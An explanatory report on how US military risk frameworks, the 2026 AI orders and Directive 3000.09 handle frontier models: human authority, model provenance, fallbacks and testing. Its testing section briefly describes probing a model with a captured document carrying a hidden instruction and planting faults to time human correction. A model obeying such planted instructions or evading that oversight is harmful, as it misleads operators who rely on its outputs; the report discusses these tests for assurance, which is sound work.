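# Risk frameworks for frontier AI in military operations: human authority, proof of which model is running, and fallbacks under attack

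## Why frontier models need a different kind of military risk framework

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually built by a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Armed forces now use these models for office work, intelligence, planning and selecting targets. A military risk framework is the set of rules a force uses to decide whether equipment is safe enough to use, who may make that decision, and what people must do when the equipment fails. Existing frameworks were developed for vehicles, aircraft, munitions and the software inside them, whose designs stay the same for long periods between upgrades. Frontier models change much faster and have far more uses.

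The best-documented case is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War). In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which service members, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models. In September 2026 a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million used it nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. A day later the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, gave a weekly figure of up to 2 million according to MeriTalk, or more than 2 million according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Either is hard to reconcile with a total of 1.7 million. Harper's figures look more reliable than those of Constantin (2026), who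 in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* put use in June at 1.5 million people a day, up from 80,000 at launch. DefenseScoop (2026), covering remarks that month by the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave 1.5 million as the number of personnel using the platform and did not mention daily use. The 80,000 were people using any AI across the whole department before the portal opened, according to Stanley in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

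### How armed forces ordinarily manage the risk of equipment

US programs follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the first amendment to that text. The standard defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, a mishap as an unintended event that kills, injures or does damage, and risk as the combination of a mishap's severity and probability. The process has eight steps, which a program can revisit. Its staff document their approach, identify the hazards, rate each one, list possible safeguards, put the chosen safeguards in place, verify that they work, obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and keep managing that risk once units have the equipment.

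For the rating, engineers place each hazard in one of four severity categories. Catastrophic covers a death or a loss of $10 million or more, while Negligible covers an injury that costs no working day or a loss below $100,000. They then choose a probability level, from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. The two together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
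|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose a truck's brakes could fail on a slope and kill the driver. The severity is Catastrophic. If test data suggest that this will probably happen at some time in a truck's life, the probability is Occasional and the risk is High. A stronger brake line might lower the probability to Remote and the risk to Serious. The risk falls below Medium only if the design removes the hazard. The standard also ranks safeguards. Designing the hazard out comes first, followed by design changes that reduce it, protective devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Where a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical, a program should avoid relying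 on procedures and training alone.

Some risk usually remains after all this. Before anyone is exposed to it, an official designated by the acquisition rules must accept it, and for Serious and High risks a user representative of equivalent standing must concur. A risk owner is a named person who accepts the remaining risk and answers for it. The government keeps a record of the exact configuration behind the decision for the life of the system, so the acceptance is tied to that configuration.

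### Where a frontier model fits badly

The same language model may do many different jobs, whereas a truck's brakes have one, and engineers can work out in advance most of what happens when they fail. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* lists writing award citations and sorting drone footage among the uses of GenAI.mil. Army teams have also built agents, programs in which a model carries out a task of several steps. An agent that a Pentagon team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a piece of cyber work from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Harper noted that the workforce had made 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026. US forces also reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude for target analysis in the war against Iran, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook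 treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

This means a model can't have a single severity rating. A wrong date from the same model is Negligible in an award citation but may be Catastrophic in a strike plan. The rating has to apply to a model doing a particular task, and the list of tasks grows every week, and no safety office draws it up. Some hazards also don't come from any single component. At the same event that MeriTalk covered, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical model with access to maintenance, supply, readiness and deployment data, each properly protected. The model could combine the data into an assessment of which units are weakest, a secret that no single document had contained.

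Probability is even harder to estimate. A language model composes its answer piece by piece from patterns it learned in training, and the same process produces both true statements and false ones, known as hallucinations, in equally confident prose. A hallucinated grid reference looks like any other, so the user gets no warning like the squeal of a worn brake. Whether the model makes an error may depend on how the user phrases the question, so a failure rate measured on one set of test questions may not hold for another. There is little public evidence on how often such errors occur in military use. BGR reports unnamed officials' concerns about hallucinations, bias and the handling of sensitive information. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that it was still unclear whether the work was any good.

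Scale also makes an error's probability hard to rate. If half a million people each ask a model ten questions a day, an error that affects one question in a million will occur about five times a day. That error seems Improbable when rated per question but is Frequent when rated across the whole force. There should be fewer mishaps than errors, since an error causes a mishap only when somebody acts on it, but the errors may not be independent. A cracked brake line disables one truck, whereas everyone who uses the same version of a model is exposed to the same flaw. The usual safeguard is an instruction to check the output. The standard ranks procedures like this as the weakest type of safeguard and warns against using them alone when lives are at stake.

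The models in military use also change often. GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini, and by the end of August 2026 the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this expansion as part of a push into everyday military work. The laboratories replace their leading models every few months, and *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) quotes Michael as seeing a "new sort of amazing advancement in AI" every month. A new version may do better on average but worse on the one task that a particular unit cares about, and tests of the previous version cannot show whether this has happened. In *AI on the Frontline*, Sarah Kreps (2025), a professor of government at Cornell, describes a historical reversal. Laser-guided bombs and early networked battle management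 were technically viable well before they came into wide use, because testing and doctrine moved slowly, whereas AI tools now reach combat within months or even weeks, with training shortened to match. US orders issued in 2026 call for even faster adoption.

The existing standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers software, including commercial products. It provides for separate risk assessments of a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular test or fielding, and it requires a new risk acceptance when mishap reports or user feedback show that a risk is higher or lower than people thought. These provisions are worth keeping. But by default an acceptance stands until such evidence appears, and when a model lasts only a few months, the evidence may well concern a version that the supplier has already withdrawn.

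### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends and formally leaves the decision to a person. Kreps discusses two Israeli examples, Gospel and Lavender, which generated very large numbers of targeting recommendations. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. An old example is Israel's Harpy, a small drone that circles over an area, searches for enemy radar emissions and dives into their source. Most military uses of frontier models so far are decision support, but whether a system counts as decision support or an autonomous weapon depends on how the software connects to a weapon, and that connection can change without any change in the model.

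People in the field describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person before it acts. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, described its AI agents this way in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026): "All work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop." With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a sailor supervises the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in automatic mode detects and fires at incoming missiles. With a human out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual engagement, which is how the Harpy works after launch.

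Which of these labels applies can change from week to week. Eubank's staff decide daily and weekly which tasks an agent may do alone and which still need a check, and they give it more freedom as it performs well. The labels also don't show whether the person has the time, information and training to disagree. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. People were in the loop throughout, and Kreps recounts that investigators found the system had performed as designed and the operators had misread ambiguous signals under stress.

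### Provenance, contested environments and fallbacks

Model provenance is the verifiable record of where a model came from, what it was built from, who changed it and which version is running. A product name such as "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" does not identify the version, because it covers many of them. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry the time, the model version, the confidence threshold and the supporting evidence, so that a commander or an investigator can reconstruct the decision. Without such a record, nobody can tell whether a bad recommendation came from the version that the testers approved. But a logged version number is only as reliable as the system that wrote it, and an intruder who swaps the model may be able to falsify the number too.

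In a contested environment, an adversary jams, deceives, intrudes on or destroys the links, data and machines that a force depends on. Daniels (2026), in the Atlantic Council report *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that US forces should expect to conduct most future operations in these environments, with communications denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. (A defence contractor and several technology firms supported the report, though the council claims full control of its content.) If a model runs in a distant data centre, a jammed link cuts the force off from it completely. The US Navy strategy that The Decoder describes would address this by running language models aboard ships, so that they keep working when communications are cut. But a ship out of contact cannot receive corrections, so it may be running a version that headquarters has already found faulty.

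A fallback is what a system or unit does, as decided in advance, when the model, its data or its link fails or can no longer be trusted. It might be a return to an earlier approved version, a manual method, or an order to hold fire. People forget manual methods they don't practise. According to The Decoder, one Navy program cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. A crew that has to fall back from this system needs people who still know the slower method, and a plan for operating during the days that method takes.

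### What "rolling" means

A rolling framework is one that the responsible officials reopen on a schedule and whenever the model, mission or threat changes materially, meaning enough to make the earlier test evidence insufficient. It keeps the eight-step cycle but reverses the default, so an approval expires unless someone renews it. If it expires, the unit goes to its fallback. No government appears to have published a complete framework of this kind.

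Software teams in Ukraine have pushed updates to Delta, a battlefield data system, within days. A force that reopened every approval at that pace would either stop using the software or start signing approvals without reading them. Much therefore depends on which changes count as material and whether the people who sign have new evidence to review. Kreps argues that common thresholds, uniform records and joint exercises need not slow adoption. That is plausible for record-keeping, which software can automate, but less so for testing, which takes skilled people and time.

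Three questions apply to every case, whether the system is a chatbot at headquarters or a drone beyond radio contact:

1. Who has authority? Human authority is the power and duty of an identified person in the chain of command to decide, approve, correct or stop what a system does. The answer should be a particular officer, with enough time and information to refuse.
2. How is the model's identity known? A supplier's assurance, an entry in a log and a cryptographic check of the files are evidence of very different strength.
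3. What happens when it fails? The answer has to cover a model that gives wrong answers while appearing to work normally, as well as one that goes silent.

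## The US orders of 2026 to adopt frontier models quickly

Two orders call for US forces to adopt new models quickly. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, issued the first on 9 January 2026, a six-page memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). President Trump signed the second, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on 5 June. NSPM-11 also demands assurance, meaning good grounds for confidence that a system will work as it should, but leaves most of the detail to documents that officials were to write by September and October.

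### Thirty days from release to the field

Hegseth treats military AI as a race. He wrote that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old, and he directed its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. This is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. Read strictly, the order requires the CDAO to make such deployment possible but does not require any unit to change models by the thirtieth day. But Hegseth also wants rapid updates "across all echelons", and he does not distinguish between office work and combat. One of the memorandum's seven "pace-setting projects", Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

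Thirty days is short by the department's standards. Software on a military network needs an authorization to operate, a formal permission to run there. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, reports that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. In the Army, permission for the office network doesn't cover equipment in the field, which needs a separate assessment.

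Hegseth's remedy is to "eliminate blockers", among which he lists authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. This could mean removing whatever slows testing down, or it could mean that testing is itself a blocker. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute.

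Acts of Congress therefore stay in force. Courtney lists several duties in the defence authorization act of December 2025, including a department-wide policy on AI security and governance within 180 days and a team, due by June 2026, to write common standards for model performance and testing. MIL-STD-882E, however, is the department's own standard, so the board could presumably waive it for a particular program. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. It does not create a standing route for one service to accept a model that another has already approved.

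The memorandum also requires the CDAO to track how fast projects deploy, how long their cycles take, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and mission effect. The list does not include a count of errors, although a bad enough error might show up as a poor mission effect. Program managers must insist on modular designs, in which an outside company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. This could help safety more than intended, because an interface that lets a unit install this month's model should also let it reinstall last month's, provided somebody has kept a copy and still has the right to run it.

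### When delay is the greater risk

The memorandum's most disputed claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its makers and users intend. Hegseth repeated the claim that month in a speech at SpaceX, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Decoder reported that the Navy later adopted it in its own strategy.

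There is a serious argument for adopting models quickly. A force that waits for more testing keeps using an older model, with that model's errors, or a slower manual method that has errors of its own. If the new model is better, people may die because of the delay, though no one will record those deaths as mishaps. And if authorization takes six months while suppliers replace their models every few months, the force will only approve models that are already out of date.

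Some failures also appear only in real use. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days, and updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. The Navy strategy that The Decoder describes includes a measure of this speed, the average time from capturing new data to a military response. Over a long war, the side with the shorter cycle gets more chances to correct its mistakes, so an opponent that tolerates more of them early on may end up with the more dependable system. Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO, evidently thinks the department is starting from behind. AFCEA, a defence technology association, quotes him as finding it "absolutely terrifying how far we have to go".

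How far the argument reaches depends on the task. Suppose a test takes *t* months and each month without the model costs the force *D*. Suppose also that a serious failure would cost *L*, and that the test, with the repairs that follow it, would lower the chance of such a failure from *p* to *q*. Waiting is then worthwhile if

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *t* × *D*.

For an award citation, *L* is trivial, so a unit may as well have the new model at once. For a strike plan, *L* could be hundreds of lives, but *D* could also be large if a war is on and the alternative is slow. *D* is usually smaller in peacetime, but Hegseth tells officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", which in effect tells them to assume a high *D* everywhere. *L* also grows with the number of people who use the same version, because its flaws affect all of them. A force can often get much of the learning from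 a small trial in which a failure does little harm. Hegseth's judgment is therefore most convincing for low-stakes work and for units already at war, and least convincing where an adequate older method exists and a mistake would kill people. The memorandum does not separate these cases.

### The four pillars of NSPM-11

NSPM-11 covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. It replaced a Biden order, National Security Memorandum 25, and has four pillars. The adoption pillar requires agencies to look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and provide frontier models "without delay", but it contains no 30-day figure. The adaptation pillar requires them to use commercial or open-source technology that suits the intended use and comes from a range of suppliers, and to customize or build their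 own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

The assurance pillar requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for testing to show that they are. It also forbids suppliers from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval. The last pillar, accountability, bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and holds commanders and agency heads responsible.

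That responsibility covers only "these obligations", meaning the ones just listed on free speech, privacy and civil liberties. It does not extend to wrong targets, although ordinary command responsibility would still apply to those. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* gives separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, both former national security officials. Horowitz reads the pillar more broadly, as making commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI, and he finds more continuity with the Biden order than the White House admits. He doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the memo.

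EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) makes the more specific complaint that Trump rescinded the Biden order without replacing the framework that came with it. That framework prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. The governance policy due on 3 September could partly fill the gap, because Trump asked for it to match the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", and those rules set minimum practices for high-impact AI. But that still left at least 90 days between the repeal and any replacement.

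NSPM-11 contains some of what a rolling framework needs. It requires agencies to review their guidance every year and the Secretary of Defense to do the same for Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. But these reviews cover policy and do not make a model's approval expire. A unit that kept to Hegseth's pace could change models several times between reviews.

### What the definitions would require of a test

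The memorandum defines each of the four qualities in its assurance pillar in one sentence and sets no pass mark for any of them. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes them together to mean a system that is secure, tested before deployment, monitored in use and "severable the moment it goes wrong". A tester would need more concrete criteria to assess, for example, a hypothetical model that reads patrol reports for a brigade's intelligence staff and lists each enemy vehicle with its location.

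Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Testers have to define the task, the conditions and what counts as a failure, such as a location that is off by more than 100 metres. They then run the model on reports that were not in its training data and whose correct answers they know. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million, the usual threshold for Improbable in MIL-STD-882E, takes about 3 million, or 100,000 a day for 30 days. Software can mark that many answers only if the correct ones are known beforehand. Testers also have to restart the count for each new version, unless they have good reason to carry over the old results.

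Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including ones the designers did not intend. To test it, testers degrade the input, which might mean using misspelled place names, half-received messages, an unfamiliar language, or a captured document with a hidden instruction to the model. They compare the resulting error rate with the rate on clean reports and with a minimum standard agreed in advance. Since no list of disturbances is complete, a pass covers only those the testers tried, and an adversary will look for others.

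The definition of steerability is the most demanding because it requires that people be able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they set. A practical test would change the objective and check whether the model's errors change to match. The model should list fewer doubtful vehicles if told that a false report is worse than a missed vehicle, and more if told the opposite. It should follow the instruction throughout a long task, including when a report contains text that conflicts with it. But such a test would measure only outputs, and evidence about *internal* behaviour would require access to the model's workings, which a commercial supplier may not give.

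Controllability requires that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it as needed, so the test covers the staff as much as the model. The testers plant a fault, such as a shift in all the coordinates, and time how long the staff take to notice it and then to correct or stop the system. The total must be shorter than the time the error takes to do harm. If strikes can follow ten minutes after a report, a staff that takes half an hour to find the fault has failed, even if it has the controls to stop the system. For contested environments, the testers should also cut the link through which the staff monitor the model.

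NSPM-11 comes closest to requiring a fallback in its definition of "AI incident response", which covers preparing for failures and attacks and recovering from them. No provision in the public text uses the term, but the classified annex may.

### What was due in September and October

Counted from 5 June, the 90-day deadline fell on 3 September and the 120-day deadline on 3 October. The main documents and projects that bear on risk are these:

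| Deliverable | Responsible | Due in 2026 | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director | 3 September | No published version known |
| Update of Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of Defense | 3 September | No published version known |
| Classified annex | No author named | 3 September | Not established |
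| Roadmap for computing, with an AI test range | President's science adviser; budget director | 3 September | Not established |
| Joint strategy for AI risk and assurance, with baseline security practices | Director of National Intelligence; Secretary of Defense; NSA director | 3 October | Not established |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluation | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director; Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Not established |
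| Joint data and model exchanges across classified networks | Director of National Intelligence; Secretaries of Defense and Energy; NSA director | 3 October, to begin | Not established |

No public text therefore shows what the new governance policy requires. In the table, "not established" means it is unknown whether officials finished the work, published it or classified it. They may have finished the test methods and the joint strategy on time even if neither is public, because both go to White House officials for review before publication and the test methods may be partly secret. The model exchanges are only required to begin.

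Name changes and reorganizations make the work harder to follow. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* notes that Trump has told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of AI in official documents. Press material carried by Soldier Systems (2026) describes a Pentagon "Super Intelligence Office" that appears to be the CDAO under a new name. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is involved in both the test methods and the strategy, was due to start a large reorganization in October and finish it in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

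The Pentagon issued one relevant rule in these weeks, though it did not present it as a product of NSPM-11. The rule, an instruction on software development, took effect on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. This provenance requirement applies to writing and testing software, so it does not cover an officer who uses a model to plan a mission.

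### Less time and fewer people for testing

Some critics of the orders do not object to speed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), published in August, called the removal of barriers long overdue but said the department had failed to expand its means of evaluation to match. On 1 May, the department went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight, with no matching increase in test staff or facilities. If each supplier released a new version every three months, the department would have to test 32 versions a year on every task that matters.

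Kane and Chaudhry mainly argue that haste defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and then work around it. They also warn of the opposite, that people will defer to a model because it writes fluently and gives exact coordinates. Both could happen, perhaps to the same user, who defers to the model until it makes a visible mistake and distrusts it afterward. As evidence of unreliability they cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Suppliers have since replaced those models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they do show how much reliability can vary between models and tasks.

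Two of their other criticisms need qualifying. They write that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. The memorandum does assign the strategy and the test methods to named officials. It does not say who must test a given model for a given task, or who can refuse it, and that omission matters more to a unit about to receive a new version. They also write that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and has said nothing about their status. But GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, was already in wide use. CDAO also reports on its website that it launched Agent Network with Indo-Pacific Command, with the first targeting agents to follow within a year, though a launch is still less than a demonstration with results.

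The evidence on reduced capacity is firmer. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether new weapons work before troops get them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that the law does not require. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO warned that the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the staff limits continue.

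Coverage is thinnest for the fastest-moving programs. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programs on the middle-tier path, a shortened route for fielding equipment quickly. The cuts to the office affect frontier models only indirectly, because it judges weapon systems and would not normally review a new chatbot version on GenAI.mil. But it also issued the Pentagon's manual for testing AI-enabled systems, which requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. And each service still sets its own standard for sufficient evidence, as Courtney found, so a small central staff cannot simply reuse one service's results for the others.

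Officials answer that faster work can also be sound. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, rejects the suggestion that placing his office under the research and engineering chief has buried it. He said in Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that the change let it "move much more quickly". The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises advanced and reliable systems, used responsibly. The claim that testing itself needs reform has some support, since program officials told GAO that problems discovered in testing had contributed to delays. But none of this addresses the complaint about staff, because a faster process still needs people to design the trials and judge the results.

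Another GAO report, published on 14 October, examined ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 current AI projects. According to KJZZ, officials on six of the ten had identified risks in operational use, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The division that teaches project teams the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and spell out the duties of the office that oversees AI. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

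## Directive 3000.09 and the rule on human judgment over force

The US orders of 2026 defer to an older rule, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, on what a person must do before a weapon fires. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The rewrite grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that it put no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive sets conditions for building and using such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, said at a briefing covered by Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

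### Three categories of weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is supposed to engage only an individual target or "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. An autonomous weapon selects targets itself once someone activates it. Some autonomous weapons, including the Phalanx but not the Harpy, are operator-supervised, meaning that a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

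A weapon's category depends partly on how people use it. A missile that finds its target after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. If the crew fired the same missile into an area without choosing a target, the missile would in effect function as an autonomous weapon.

### What the rule asks of a person

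The central requirement is that people must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use these weapons. The directive does not define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. The phrase "in the loop" doesn't occur in it either. The requirement concerns the weapon's design, and a commander may exercise the judgment long before any shot, because reviewers look for it in the planning of an attack as well as in the use of the weapon. What a person has to do at the moment of firing therefore varies by category:

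| Category | Who selects the target | The person's role when the weapon fires |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Has already selected the target; the weapon may choose when to fire |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | The weapon | Can intervene and end the engagement |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | The weapon | None; judgment comes earlier, in the decision to launch |

Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons must also do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may fire. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. But the directive doesn't set a minimum time for a decision or a minimum amount of information to base it on. If an officer launched forty drones after looking at a map for ten seconds, it would be hard to prove that the officer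 broke the rule on judgment, though the launch might well violate the law of war.

### The obligations in order

**Verification and testing.** Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic trials, whichever purchasing route it takes. The trials must include an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, attack the system's networks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. These measures are meant to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, but the directive sets no numerical threshold. The 2012 version used stronger wording, requiring that the measures "ensure" it.

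A weapon must complete an engagement within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The directive added the limit on area in 2023. The commander sets both limits, so a ten-minute search of one valley and a two-day search of a whole province could both comply.

The directive requires controls that show trained operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But only an operator-supervised weapon has to let a person stop an engagement in time. An unsupervised weapon must end the engagement itself, which works only if its software correctly detects that it has reached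 a limit.

The directive requires designers to provide anti-tamper mechanisms, cybersecurity and system safety under MIL-STD-882E, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. They must also use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. This is hard to meet with a large neural network, because its makers often cannot explain a particular output. The directive does not explicitly require proof of which software version is running at launch.

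Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The Deputy Secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not allow a waiver to cover the weapon's legal review. The 2023 version dropped that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires each service to conduct a legal review.

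**Exemptions.** Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment

The defensive weapons on this list may target only equipment, such as incoming missiles. All four kinds must still meet the other obligations.

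Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the senior review is. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When civil society groups asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

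### When communications are lost

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence.

The directive addresses the loss of a communications link only indirectly. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. A weapon that cannot finish within its permitted time and area must stop or get further instructions from its operator, and without a link it can only stop. But the directive does not require a drone that is still within those limits to stop merely because an enemy has jammed its link.

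The change may matter less than it appears. The 2012 rule applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so officials could already approve an autonomous weapon that kept operating on its own after losing its link. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 text requires senior review of weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes unless they are exempt. But the 2012 text gave engineers a plain instruction on lost links, which they now have to infer from several clauses.

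### One weapon through the review

Suppose the Army wants a small armed drone that searches a 10 km by 10 km area for up to 40 minutes and attacks any mobile rocket launcher its software recognizes, without human approval.

1. The drone is an armed, guided system, so the directive applies.
2. Nobody picks out a particular launcher beforehand, and "mobile rocket launchers" is a type of target and not a specific group. The drone is therefore an autonomous weapon.
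3. It attacks instead of defending, and it uses lethal force, so no exemption applies.
4. Before formal development, the Army submits it for the first review. The three officials check that the design can keep the drone within its box and its 40 minutes, and that its targeting logic accounts for the risk to non-targets, such as civilian lorries that resemble launchers. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
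5. Before fielding, the officials want results. Trials must have covered enemy countermeasures such as decoys and jamming, operators must have shown that they can exercise judgment with the system, and the Army must have a way to monitor changes in the environment, the data and the drone's use. If the officials refuse, the Army may not field it.

Suppose the Army changes the drone's software after fielding. A clearer operator display would need suitable testing but no new senior review. Adding fuel lorries to the target list would make the target set substantially different, so the drone would have to go through both reviews again.

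It is harder to tell whether a new recognition model for the same launchers needs a review. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones and take it outside the scope of the approval. The new model might recognize launchers better on average but mistake a different kind of lorry for one. The directive gives no measure of a substantial difference. A service may ask the working group whether a review is necessary, but the directive does not specify who decides if they disagree. Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for clarity about who makes this decision.

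The enemy may also change tactics while the software stays the same, for instance by parking decoys beside schools. Under the directive, new countermeasures are a reason for another review only when the weapon is a modified version of an approved one, so an unmodified drone would presumably keep its approval. The Army's monitoring should then show that the drone needs more testing, and commanders may use it only in ways consistent with its earlier testing and approval.

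Testing after a change now also depends more on discretion. The 2012 text required testing of "any further changes" after the main operational trials, including a software check that critical safety features still worked. The 2023 text requires "appropriate" testing as determined by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Director's office has since lost about half its authorized civilian posts.

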